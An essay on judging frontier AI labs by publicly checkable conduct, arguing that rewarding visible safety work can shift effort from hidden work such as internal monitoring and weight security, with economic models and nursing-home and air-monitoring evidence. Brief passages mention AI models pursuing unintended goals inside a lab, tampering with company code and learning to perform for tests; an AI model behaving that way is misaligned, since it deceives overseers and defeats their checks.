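# Judging AI labs by what outsiders can check, and what that misses

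## Why some people judge AI labs only by what outsiders can check

A legitimacy test for an AI company is a set of conditions the company must meet for its most advanced work to count as justified. The test applies to frontier labs, which train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. People ask whether this work is justified because some of those who run the labs think the technology could do enormous harm, but build it anyway.

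In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that if careful people refuse to build AI, the world loses the benefits or authoritarian powers get the technology instead, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic's middle way, which he calls a "race to the top", is to show that a cautious company can also succeed commercially, so that its rivals have to compete on safety. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he adds that people should not think of the risk as a roll of the dice, because its size depends heavily on the choices of whoever builds the systems. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the research institute GovAI, summarises the competitive argument that if a cautious lab slowed down alone, it would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research, and less responsible developers could take the lead.

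The argument has some appeal outside the companies too. In *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, Eli Tyre notes that almost any lab's model, when asked for its favourite animal in one word, will nearly always answer "octopus". Tyre wants to know where in training that habit appears. To find out, researchers would have to rerun parts of the training with variations. They would then have to do the same for habits that matter more, such as willingness to lie or resistance to shutdown. That takes the staff, infrastructure and money to train models, and possibly a frontier lab.

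Others are unpersuaded. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells researchers to leave in his open letter *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Joe Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. He was leaving for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates the safety of the companies' systems.

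Some people take a position between defending the labs and wanting the work to stop, and would accept a frontier lab that met certain conditions. Tyre, for example, wants executives to say in most of their interviews, and in nearly all their testimony to government, that a global pause will be imperative if nobody can reliably shape the motives of near-superintelligent systems. He wants someone to sit down with every new employee and explain that the company plans to pause one day and that their shares might then collapse in value. He also wants the lab to have a record of honesty, very strong security, good judgement, and a board with no financial stake in the company and the power to call the pause.

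A condition is checkable if outsiders can confirm, without the lab's cooperation, that it has been met. Only some of the conditions on Tyre's list are checkable. Anyone can find out online whether the executives give the speech, but outsiders can't find out what a new employee hears in the first week. When a reader asked how the actual labs scored, another commenter could only guess that they all fail every condition, though Anthropic might argue for partial credit on a few. Other proposals are also hard for outsiders to check. *Principles for the AGI Race*, by the former OpenAI employee William Saunders, asks labs to seek authority for their decisions that is as broad and legitimate "as is possible under the circumstances", but only the lab knows the circumstances well.

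### The case for checkable conditions

One response is to drop everything that outsiders cannot confirm. The best reason for doing so is the record of promises.

Most frontier labs have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the frameworks of twelve companies and finds that the same elements recur, including capability thresholds, protection against theft of the model and conditions for halting a release. Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) recounts that the company abandoned a commitment not to move ahead if doing so would be dangerous. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, told Mowshowitz's readers that Anthropic employees had assured him more than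 a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, had once told a skeptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear" and that the skeptic had evidently not read the document.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the change from inside Anthropic, defends it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He points out that the text always allowed revision, and he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression of something firmer. Who is right hardly matters for judging a lab. Outsiders who gave Anthropic credit in 2023 for what it would do later had to withdraw it in 2026, unlike those who gave credit only for what the company had already done. Mowshowitz comes close to this position, since he sees much more hope in a lab taking a particular stand now than in a lab saying that it will take one later.

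A lab's motives are no more reliable a guide than its promises. In a sentence that Lifland quotes while disagreeing with the surrounding policy, Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on what the company's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe. Sincerity doesn't help much either. Bengio describes spending years believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. If that account is right, an interviewer could establish that a lab's leaders mean what they say and still learn little about whether they would stop.

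Counting only evidence that outsiders can check also holds every lab to the same standard. The fullest statement of such a rule is in Rashid Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters* (2026). The paper presents an index of how far the people affected by AI can shape it, not of whether a lab is safe, but the same reasoning applies. Mushkani gives credit only for practices that leave public, auditable traces, such as a policy with a date and a scope, so a press release without those details doesn't count. Material behind a login or a non-disclosure agreement doesn't count as primary evidence, because the affected people cannot inspect it, and private assurances to the project team earn no credit. These rules leave the scorer less discretion and allow a third party to redo the scoring.

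Public evidence makes disputes easier to settle. Habryka has accused Anthropic of going back on its word twice. The older accusation is that the company let people believe it would not push forward the frontier of AI capabilities, and he concedes that the evidence for this is largely private and looks ambiguous from outside. The newer one concerns the company's scaling policy, for which he says "we have great receipts", meaning the published text and the comment threads. People still argue about what the word "commitment" meant, but they can all refer to the same text.

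Finally, people can judge a lab this way without knowing anyone who works there. Zach Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch*, which announced a website that scored labs on safety, drew a complaint that the scores ignored a big OpenAI pledge. In July 2023 the company had promised its team for controlling superintelligent AI 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, for use over four years. Stein-Perlman answered that outsiders could not tell how much this was, and that it might be quite little by 2027 because computing use was growing exponentially. The discussion then turned to conversations in which OpenAI employees said the team had so much computing power that colleagues resented it. This may have been true, but readers who had not been part of those conversations could not judge how reliable the report was.

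In a later post, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies commitments*, Stein-Perlman concludes that a lab that identifies a good action should take it, announce it and demonstrate it, partly so that the lab gets credit and other labs copy it. On this view, a lab that complains it is unfair to be judged only on public evidence can often fix the problem itself by publishing more evidence.

These are strong reasons not to count a lab's promises, but weaker reasons to ignore what it does out of sight, which is what the objection is about.

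### The objection

A lab's visible conduct is what outsiders can observe: releases, the system cards that describe a model and its tests, published policies, research, and public lobbying. Conduct they normally can't observe is hidden. A single document can involve both. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) provides for published Risk Reports, with rules for redaction and outside review. Anyone can check that a report exists, but it is harder to check whether the work behind it was good. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls public information "valuable but insufficient" because it rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

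With those two terms, the objection to a test made only of checkable conditions goes like this:

1. Passing the test is worth something to the lab.
2. The test covers only visible conduct.
3. Visible and hidden conduct compete for the same staff, time and money.
4. Much of the danger lies in hidden conduct.
5. So the test may certify a lab that is getting worse.

Stephen Casper's *Analogies between scaling labs and misaligned superintelligent AI* (2024) makes an early, related argument. Casper calls the labs "dark grey boxes" that seldom reveal anything unflattering, and he applies Goodhart's law to them: a measure tends to lose its value once people are rewarded for scoring well on it. A Google DeepMind employee objected that most of the post applies equally to individual safety researchers, who also need money and have interests of their own. Casper replied that a slight mismatch between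 measure and goal does more damage when something powerful is optimizing for the measure, and labs are far more powerful than researchers. That seems right, though the numbered version of the argument assumes only that a lab knows what it is judged on and has a budget, not that it resembles a rogue AI.

The benefits of a good reputation for safety are hard to dispute. Habryka says the old scaling policy gave Anthropic's senior employees "social license" to work there, and Mowshowitz says people made major life decisions based on what they thought the company had promised. A reputation for safety also helps with recruitment. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* criticises the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for listing jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety. Amodei's race to the top depends on these benefits, since rivals will compete on safety only if they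 gain something from looking safe.

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues most clearly that much of the danger is hidden. Crash tests suit cars because a car mainly endangers people once it is on the road. But a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company, because thieves may copy it, employees may misuse it, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended.

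Internal deployment is a lab's use of its own models, often unreleased ones, in its research, engineering and operations. According to *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks*, these models write security-critical code and analyse safety test results, and there is little public evidence that anyone monitors most of this work.

Security mainly means protecting the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and METR notes that the risk of theft begins as soon as the weights exist and persists even if the lab never releases anything.

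Boards and executives decide whether a worrying test result delays a release or a safety team gets its budget. Outsiders usually learn the outcome but seldom the reasons. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and pressure from staff and investors brought him back. Months later, Casper was still complaining that the company had not explained the events.

The remaining premise, competition for staff, time and money, is the least certain. The best testimony on it comes from Karnofsky and is mixed. He reports that the old scaling policy pushed Anthropic's security effort towards a handful of measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave the company's network. He worries that the company therefore neglected the many small, "unsexy" improvements that guard against all sorts of attack. He also warns that public commitments can divert safety-minded staff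 from their real priorities into compliance, and that people who find a requirement unreasonable will follow its wording but forget its purpose.

Yet Karnofsky credits the same policy with protections against misuse that Anthropic would otherwise not have built. Anthropic also published a report on those safeguards, and when someone proposed loosening one, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. So visible work sometimes supports hidden work. Karnofsky had reason to dwell on the faults of a policy he was replacing, and the pressure he describes came from the company's own commitments, whereas a legitimacy test would come from outsiders. His account shows that publicity can draw effort away from unglamorous work, but not how often it does.

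### Two effects that need separate treatment

The objection conflates two parts of observability bias, the error that comes from judging a lab by visible conduct alone. The first part, the missing-evidence effect, arises because the evaluator has left out something important, and it would exist even if the lab had never heard of the test. The second part, the effort-shifting effect, arises only because the lab reacts to the test by moving effort from hidden conduct to visible conduct.

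Suppose a lab's visible and hidden conduct are each marked out of ten and count equally. In this hypothetical case, the lab earns 7 for visible conduct and would earn 4 for hidden conduct. An evaluator who sees only the visible conduct gives the lab a 7, but a fair mark would be 5.5. This gap of 1.5 comes entirely from missing evidence. The lab then notices that people care about the mark and reassigns some staff, which raises its visible mark to 8 and lowers its hidden mark to 2. The evaluator now gives it an 8, but a fair mark would be 5. The gap has doubled to 3, and the lab's reaction caused the increase. The lab has also become worse overall while its published mark has gone up. If its visible mark had risen to 9 instead, the lab would have been no worse overall than before, but the evaluator would have overrated it by 3.5.

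Missing evidence can also make a lab look worse than it is. A reader told Stein-Perlman that Google had better information security than OpenAI or Anthropic. He agreed, but said he could not find objective criteria, based on public information, that would capture it. Google was probably losing marks for something it did well, even though no one had moved staff or gamed the assessment. Shifting effort has the opposite effect. When a lab moves effort from work outsiders can't see to work they can, its visible record makes the hidden work look better than it is.

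One can show that evidence is missing from a lab's public record by comparing the record with what auditors, employees or investigators find inside the lab at about the same time. A mismatch doesn't establish the cause, because the lab may have been weak on security long before anyone thought of scoring it. Showing that effort has shifted requires evidence that hidden conduct got worse once the test began to matter and, preferably, that it did not get worse at similar organisations that faced no such test.

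The two problems also need different remedies. When evidence is missing, evaluators need more access, or at least need to be honest about the gap. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to see governance records and the allocation of computing power, and to interview staff. Amodei's November proposals, as listed in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), include evaluators who work inside the labs with access like an employee's. An evaluator without such access can still report a wide range instead of a single score, but that doesn't stop a lab from taking an engineer off server maintenance to help write a system card. Preventing that requires changing the lab's incentives, either by rewarding a good public record less or by counting hidden conduct in the verdict. Adding more public items to the checklist might backfire, since each new item gives the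 lab another reason to move someone off work that outsiders can't see.

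## How rewarding visible conduct can weaken hidden conduct

The worry that a lab will neglect whatever nobody assesses is a version of Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart proposed at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975. His wording was narrower than the modern saying about measures and targets. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote him as saying that a pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

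Goodhart had a monetary pattern in mind. An online account, *Goodhart’s law* (2018), evidently by Goodhart, recalls that central banks in the early 1970s each picked the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income, and tried to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and a property crash explained some of the trouble, but the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart meant his remark as a joke and based it on a few observations, so it serves as a warning but doesn't prove that every measure fails.

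Something similar could happen to system cards. When nobody scored them, a thorough card was probably a fair sign of a careful company, because the habits that produce good public tests also tend to produce good internal security. Once recruits, customers and commentators reward thorough cards, a careless company has a reason to write one too. According to the same account, authorities who set a target like to show that they have met it, and may ignore manipulation of the figures. People who have publicly endorsed a lab, or joined it because of its record, have a similar reason not to examine it too closely.

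Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways a measure can diverge from a goal, and three of them can occur even when no lab is trying to please anyone. The regressional variant affects every imperfect measure. If an evaluator picks the lab with the best system card out of a dozen, that lab is probably good, but it has probably also been lucky or has a talent for writing system cards, so its hidden conduct will tend to be worse than the card suggests. In the extremal variant, a link that held over the usual range fails outside it. A lab that publishes ten tests may well be more careful than one that publishes none, but a lab that publishes a thousand may not be more careful than one that publishes a hundred. In the causal variant, the evaluator changes the measure directly. An evaluator who gives every lab a template for a good safety framework will soon see better frameworks, whether or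 not safety improves.

The adversarial variant fits a lab that knows how people judge it. One form is the cobra effect, named after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Manheim and Garrabrant model the agent's new goal as its old goal plus the regulator's measure. The agent then raises the measure in a way the regulator had overlooked because nobody used to bother with it. A lab could do this by improving the presentation of its system cards. While every lab spent little on presentation, differences between system cards mostly reflected differences in testing, but that stops being true when some labs hire better writers.

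Another adversarial form is Campbell's law, the warning that an indicator attracts more corruption as more decisions depend on it. Here the agent already has its own aims and looks for actions that both score well and serve them. A lab that wanted approval and faster products might publish safety research that also improves its products, and neglect research that could only delay a release. The cobra effect is closer to effort-shifting, because the reward itself changes the lab's aims.

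El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when pushing a measure too far does nothing for the goal, and strong when it damages the goal. They prove that which form applies depends on the tails of the distribution of the gap between measure and goal, or roughly on how often the gap is enormous. If enormous gaps are not very rare, pushing the measure up can damage the goal. This is a concern for people who judge labs by their public record, because that record might be a fair guide most of the time but disastrously wrong in the one case where someone steals the model weights.

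A lab can shift effort without cheating. It may publish a system card in which every word is true, and just have fewer people left to look after its servers. This differs from the cases in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, where the visible result is misleading. The paper compares the testing of AI models with the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. It adds that a model can learn to perform for a test without anyone telling it to.

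### Why effort moves to the work that counts

Economists explain the shift with the multitask model in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure only some of them well. Paying for the measured tasks makes the worker try harder, but it also affects how the worker divides attention between tasks. The paper's main example is a dispute about paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics thought a fixed salary would be better because they expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of teaching the basic skills on the test.

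The model supports the critics' view under certain conditions. The case for rewarding one task weakens as the other tasks competing for the worker's attention become harder to measure. If the employer can't measure the second task at all, the only way to encourage it through pay is to reward the first task less. In the extreme case where the worker has no preference between the tasks, any reward for the measured task leads the worker to spend every hour on it.

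Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer a builder a bonus for finishing remodelling on time, although delays are common and miserable. A homeowner can easily check the date but can't easily specify courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If the job is worthless without those qualities, the best contract is a flat fee. Commercial buyers can specify and monitor quality better, and their contracts often include clauses about timely completion.

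Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that people enjoy working up to a point, and that teachers would teach some higher-order thinking without a bonus. Their model needs this assumption because if workers did only what they were paid for, there would be no unmeasured work to lose. A lab's staff may likewise do a good deal of security work because they think it is important.

The comparison is loose in one respect, because a frontier lab has no employer who sets its bonus for being safe. The lab's reward for visible conduct comes from the reactions of many people, including job applicants, journalists and politicians, and no single evaluator can reduce it. But an evaluator can decide how much credit to give for a good publication, or try to make some hidden conduct count as well, for instance through random inspection.

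A flat fee isn't always best in the model either. When teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a larger reward for basic skills is better, because the unmeasured task benefits too. So whether rewarding the measured task helps or hurts the unmeasured one depends on how the two interact.

### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented numbers. A lab chooses an amount of visible effort, v, and an amount of hidden effort, h, to make this sum as large as possible:

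pv + m(v + h) − (v² + h²)/2 − gvh

The term pv is what the lab gains from outsiders, where p is the reward for each unit of visible effort. The term m(v + h) is the lab's own concern for safety, which covers both kinds of effort equally. The squared terms make each extra unit of effort harder than the one before. The last term, gvh, describes how far the two efforts compete. Doing more of one makes the other harder if g is positive, as when both need the same engineers, and easier if g is negative. g lies between −1 and 1.

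At the best choice, one more unit of either effort brings in exactly what it costs. This gives two conditions:

p + m = v + gh

m = h + gv

The reward p does not appear in the second condition, so it affects hidden effort only through v. When p goes up, the lab does more visible work. If the two efforts compete, this makes hidden work more expensive, and the lab does less of it. Solving the two conditions gives:

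v = (p + m(1 − g))/(1 − g²)

h = (m(1 − g) − gp)/(1 − g²)

The table sets m at 1 and compares a lab that gets no reward for visible effort with one that gets a reward of 0.5.

| g | p | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Total if both count equally | Total if hidden effort counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (compete) | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 (compete) | 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 |
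| 0 (independent) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| 0 (independent) | 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 4.50 |
| −0.5 (support) | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
| −0.5 (support) | 0.5 | 2.67 | 2.33 | 5.00 | 9.67 |

When the efforts compete, the reward doubles visible effort and halves hidden effort. Whether this is bad depends on how much hidden effort matters. If both count equally, total safety rises from 1.33 to 1.67. If hidden effort counts three times as much, total safety falls from 2.67 to 2.33. A critic of legitimacy tests therefore has to show that effort moves and also argue that the hidden work lost mattered more than the visible work gained.

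Each unit of visible effort that the reward adds reduces hidden effort by g units, so total safety falls when g times the weight on hidden effort is greater than 1. If g is 0.5, total safety falls when hidden effort counts more than twice as much as visible effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's more general formula has the same threshold, beyond which the employer's best reward for the measured task is negative.

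When visible and hidden efforts support each other, rewarding only visible conduct improves hidden conduct instead. With g at −0.5, the reward raises hidden effort from 2 to 2.33, and total safety goes up whichever weight one uses.

The lab's own concern for safety, m, affects how much hidden effort it makes but not how much the reward reduces that effort. If m were 2 instead of 1 and the efforts competed, hidden effort would fall from 1.33 to 1, the same drop of a third of a unit as when m is 1. That lab would still do more hidden work than the less concerned lab did without the reward. The reward would reduce hidden effort less if it also made the lab care more, for example by attracting staff who insist on good security. If m rose from 1 to 1.5 along with the reward, hidden effort would return to 0.67.

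The example favors visible conduct in one way by adding the two kinds of effort together. This lets an excellent system card make up for poor security, though the card is no help once a thief has the model weights. If a lab is only as safe as its weaker side, the reward in the competing case cuts safety from 0.67 to 0.33, so the harm is clear without any weighting. With these numbers, hidden effort would reach zero at a reward of 1, where the formulas stop applying.

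### Which kinds of work compete

Writing for the public probably competes with hidden work, at least in the short run. Few people understand a new model's dangerous capabilities well, and they are in high demand in the weeks before a release. If they spend an afternoon on questions about the system card, they have less time to find out what colleagues are doing with the model inside the company. Security engineers likewise have less time to improve security while they are writing up last year's improvements. Experiments for a paper may also need the same chips as the monitoring of internal use. Over several years a lab can hire more people and buy more chips, so the competition should ease, though the attention of senior executives is harder to expand.

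Evaluations are different because a lab can reuse them internally. Suppose a lab develops a test of whether its models can break into computer networks, because readers expect to see the result in a system card. Running that test on an unreleased model that employees already use takes much less work than building it did. The lab still has to run it early enough, since a test finished the week before launch comes too late for the months in which employees were already using the model. Some internal dangers also need their own tests, because a test of whether a model would help a criminal doesn't show whether it would tamper with the company's code.

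Building the tests for a system card therefore supports hidden work, while polishing the document competes with it for effort. Evaluators are less likely to draw effort away from hidden work if they reward the quality of the tests rather than the document's length and presentation.

The misuse protections that Karnofsky credits to Anthropic's scaling policy are an example of public and hidden work supporting each other. Making them withstand jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, took a lot of work that outsiders would hardly notice. Engineers had to build filters into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to decide which customers could have exemptions and make sure that partners offering the models on their own platforms ran the same filters. Much of this depended on busy people in departments with other priorities, and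 those in charge of the work could cite the written policy when asking for their help.

But Karnofsky also worries that the policy drew effort away from routine security work. So g probably has no single value for a lab, or even for one public commitment, and may be negative in one department and positive in another.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also offer a partial remedy, which is to assign easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. A lab could, for example, keep its security engineers from working on the system card. This would protect the engineers' time but not their team's budget, because executives would still decide how many people each team gets and could favor the teams whose work outsiders see.

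### When policy and practice separate

In the multitask model, whoever runs the lab knows how both kinds of work are going and trades one off against the other. Sociologists have described organisations that prefer not to find out how their work is going. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that schools, hospitals and companies adopt many of their departments, policies and procedures because society regards them as proper, and that this brings legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival whether or not the procedures work. A university that hires a Nobel laureate may attract grants and good students even if it gets less teaching for its money.

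General rules often fit the actual work badly. If managers enforced them strictly, the work would suffer, and if managers inspected closely, they would create a record of their own inconsistency. Meyer and Rowan say that organisations avoid this problem by decoupling, or letting formal policy and daily practice separate. Managers leave the work to professionals and keep the goals vague. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and hospitals, for example, try to ignore information about how many patients they cure. Insiders and outsiders assume in good faith that somebody competent is doing what the policy describes.

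Decoupling is harder for organisations when outsiders can inspect what they produce. Meyer and Rowan point out that customers and governments can inspect a car, whereas it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. A frontier lab is a bit like both a car maker and a school. Customers quickly find out whether a model writes good code, but very few can tell whether the lab's safety work is good, so decoupling is more likely in safety.

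Decoupling can happen even when a lab has enough staff, and a bigger budget wouldn't fix it. It can also discourage a lab from learning things about itself. GovAI reports Anthropic's argument that its old scaling policy created such an incentive. The company had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher capability thresholds, because it would then have to adopt very costly protections or even pause. Stricter public promises strengthened this incentive by requiring more of the company after an unwelcome finding. However, the existence of this incentive isn't evidence that anyone acted on it. In May 2025, Anthropic activated a stricter set of protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low, although it had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

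Meyer and Rowan expect organisations in the same industry to look alike on paper while differing in practice. Frontier labs do look alike on paper. According to Anthropic's announcement of its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the original policy. But companies also copy each other's good ideas, and similar documents don't show how much the labs' practices differ.

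A lab can decouple its stated policies from its practice without shifting any effort from hidden to visible conduct. It might adopt an impressive framework, get credit for it and carry on as before. The public would then overrate the lab, but its hidden conduct would be no worse than if nobody had asked for a framework.

### What would prove that effort has shifted

For this reason, a gap between a lab's image and its practice is not enough to show that rewarding visible conduct weakened hidden conduct. Suppose an investigator gets inside a lab and finds the pattern from the worked example, with visible effort at 1.33 and hidden effort at 0.33. The reward might have caused it. But a lab that nobody scored would make the same choice if it placed an extra value of 0.5 on each unit of visible effort for its own reasons, perhaps because its researchers like to publish. A taste for publishing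 and a reward for publishing have the same effect in the formula, so the investigator can't tell them apart by observing the lab once.

OpenAI's pledge of computing power to its team for controlling superintelligent AI is a real case of such a gap. The Next Web reports that the company dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year into the four-year pledge, after both its leaders left. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". This is good evidence that a public promise was a poor guide to what followed, but weak evidence for effort-shifting. Leike complained that products had come before safety, and customers would pay for products even if nobody judged a lab's legitimacy.

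Proving that a test weakened hidden conduct requires measuring that conduct before and after the test began to matter. Possible measures include the number of days a lab takes to fix a serious security flaw and the share of internal model use that somebody monitors. The earlier figures should come from records staff made at the time, because people may misremember the past as better than it was. Visible conduct should also have improved over the same period. If both got worse, the lab may have been short of money or in a hurry.

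Comparing the lab with others helps rule out such explanations. Suppose a lab took 10 days to fix a serious flaw before a new scorecard appeared and 16 days afterwards, while a similar lab that the scorecard left out went from 10 days to 14. Whatever slowed the second lab probably accounts for 4 of the first lab's 6 extra days, leaving 2 that the scorecard might explain. Staff records showing that engineers moved from security to publications would strengthen the case that the scorecard contributed to the delay.

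Labs that face no outside judgement may be hard to find, since the best-known companies all attract scrutiny, but some have more at stake than others. A lab that recruits on its reputation for safety should respond more strongly to a safety scorecard than one that doesn't. Researchers can also compare different kinds of work within the same organisations. Lu (2012) did this in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, comparing reported and unreported measures of care in nursing homes.

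Evidence could also come from what happens when the pressure eases. Anthropic dropped some of its old requirements in February 2026. If its routine security work then improved faster than its rivals' did, this would suggest that the requirements had been holding that work back, although other changes at the company over the same months could also explain the improvement.

Gasser and colleagues want regulators and auditors to check regularly whether a measure still tracks what it is meant to track. Such checks could reveal that system cards had become a worse guide to security, but would not by themselves show why. The cards could become a worse guide even while labs' hidden conduct improved, if the cards improved faster. Evaluators who saw that pattern would have reason to correct their scores, but not to stop rewarding good system cards.

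## Evidence from nursing homes, air monitoring and car emissions

Researchers have made such comparisons in other fields, where they could later measure what the original test had left out. American nursing homes are one of the best-studied cases. In 2002 the federal agency that runs the Medicare and Medicaid health programmes began publishing a report card comparing homes on a short list of measures, such as the share of residents who needed help with daily activities. The report card started in six states in April and went nationwide in November, so homes in the other states could serve as a comparison group during the months between.

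### Nursing homes after public reporting

Lu found that after the report card appeared, nursing homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Demand for places also began to respond to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to raise them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other resources that go into good care, so they had probably shifted effort to the published measures rather than saved money.

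A companion paper, Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, studies 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors check about 190 aspects of a home and issue a citation for each one that falls below the minimum standard. In the six pilot states, the share of residents with bladder or bowel problems fell by about one percentage point, from an average of 4.6 percent. The share who were bedfast also fell, but three other published measures hardly changed. Meanwhile, homes in these states received 1.2 more citations per inspection than expected from the trend elsewhere.

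The extra citations were for residents' quality of life and for administration, while citations for unpublished aspects of care itself barely changed. Lu suggests that some of this care improved because it involved the same work as the published measures, while other parts got worse because they competed with those measures for nurses' time, and the two effects cancelled out.

A determined family could still look up a home's citations for these unpublished aspects, but would have struggled to compare them with another home's. Lu also warns that residents may not have been worse off overall, because the published measures may have been the ones that mattered most for their health.

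Werner, Konetzka and Kruse reached a more favourable conclusion in *Impact of Public Reporting on Unreported Quality of Care* (2009). They found that unreported care improved overall after public reporting began. The gains were largest in homes that scored well on the published measures or had improved on them substantially. In low-scoring homes, unreported care stayed the same or got worse.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Werner and colleagues studied the care of patients recovering from a hospital stay, whereas the decline in Lu's companion paper was in quality of life and administration. A home that hires a better head nurse to raise its published scores will probably improve other nursing too, but this does nothing for residents' social life or the home's paperwork. Lu's companion paper also covers only the first few months of the policy, when homes had little time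 to hire anyone. And quality could have risen on average across thousands of homes while falling in the weakest ones, which had the most catching up to do and perhaps the fewest staff.

But not all clinical care improved. Another study led by Werner, *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, used small homes exempt from the report card as a comparison group. Two of the three published measures improved. The unpublished rate of preventable hospital readmissions within 30 days did not improve significantly and in some cases got worse.

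*Shipping out instead of shaping up* (2013) concludes that nursing homes sent away higher-risk patients to improve their published scores. A patient counted towards a home's scores only after a minimum stay, and once public reporting began, more patients went back to hospital before reaching that cutoff. This is much worse than neglecting paperwork, because the homes raised their scores by doing something bad for patients.

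Some of the improvement may also have been in reporting rather than in care. Homes supply most of the data for the quality measures, and *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* cites research that found substantial underreporting of problems on at least some of them. Grabowski and Town (2011), in *Does Information Matter?*, used the same staggered start as Lu and found that the report card generally made no difference to quality or demand, although homes with more local competitors improved more. So there is evidence that nursing homes shifted effort, but it is patchy, and it is strongest for work that had little in common with the published measures.

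### Air quality on days without monitoring

Air pollution offers clearer evidence, because the same places are monitored on some days and not on others. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below a legal limit. Running a monitor every day costs about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one day in six, so the agency lets many sites use the cheaper schedule. It publishes the monitoring dates in advance.

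Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to estimate pollution on the other five days. The sample covered 1,193 monitoring sites in 563 counties from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was on average 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days than on monitored ones. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's particle level in the previous month had exceeded the annual limit, and almost zero when the air had recently been clean.

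It is hard to think of anything else that would follow a six-day cycle, but Zou also looked for other explanations. Sites that monitored every day showed no gap on the same calendar. Neither did more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day schedule but measured pollutants with no legal limit. Zou also followed 490 sites that eventually closed. The gap around them was about 2.1 percent while they were open and disappeared after they closed.

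Local governments may have helped produce the gap, since the penalties for dirty air fall on whole counties rather than particular factories. Many issue warnings on bad days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found that they were about 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. The difference is only about 100 warnings, but it is one of the few direct signs of a response to the monitoring schedule.

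After a monitor closed, pollution rose on the days when it would have been running and stayed about the same on other days. The schedule had therefore led people to pollute less on monitored days without polluting more on the others, which made the air seem cleaner than it was to anyone relying on the monitors. A critic of legitimacy tests can cite Zou to show that organisations behave better when they are being tested, but not to show that a test worsens what it doesn't measure.

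Nursing homes behave similarly when inspectors visit. In *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, Chen and Dillender (2025) found from daily payroll records that on the peak day of the response, nurses worked 10.2 more hours in total than usual and nurse assistants 6.6 more. Homes also admitted 9 percent fewer patients on the peak day and temporarily discharged 4 percent more, mostly to hospitals, which left fewer residents for each member of staff. Nearly all of these changes ended as soon as the inspection did. The inspections are officially unannounced, though anecdotes suggest that some homes know roughly when to expect them.

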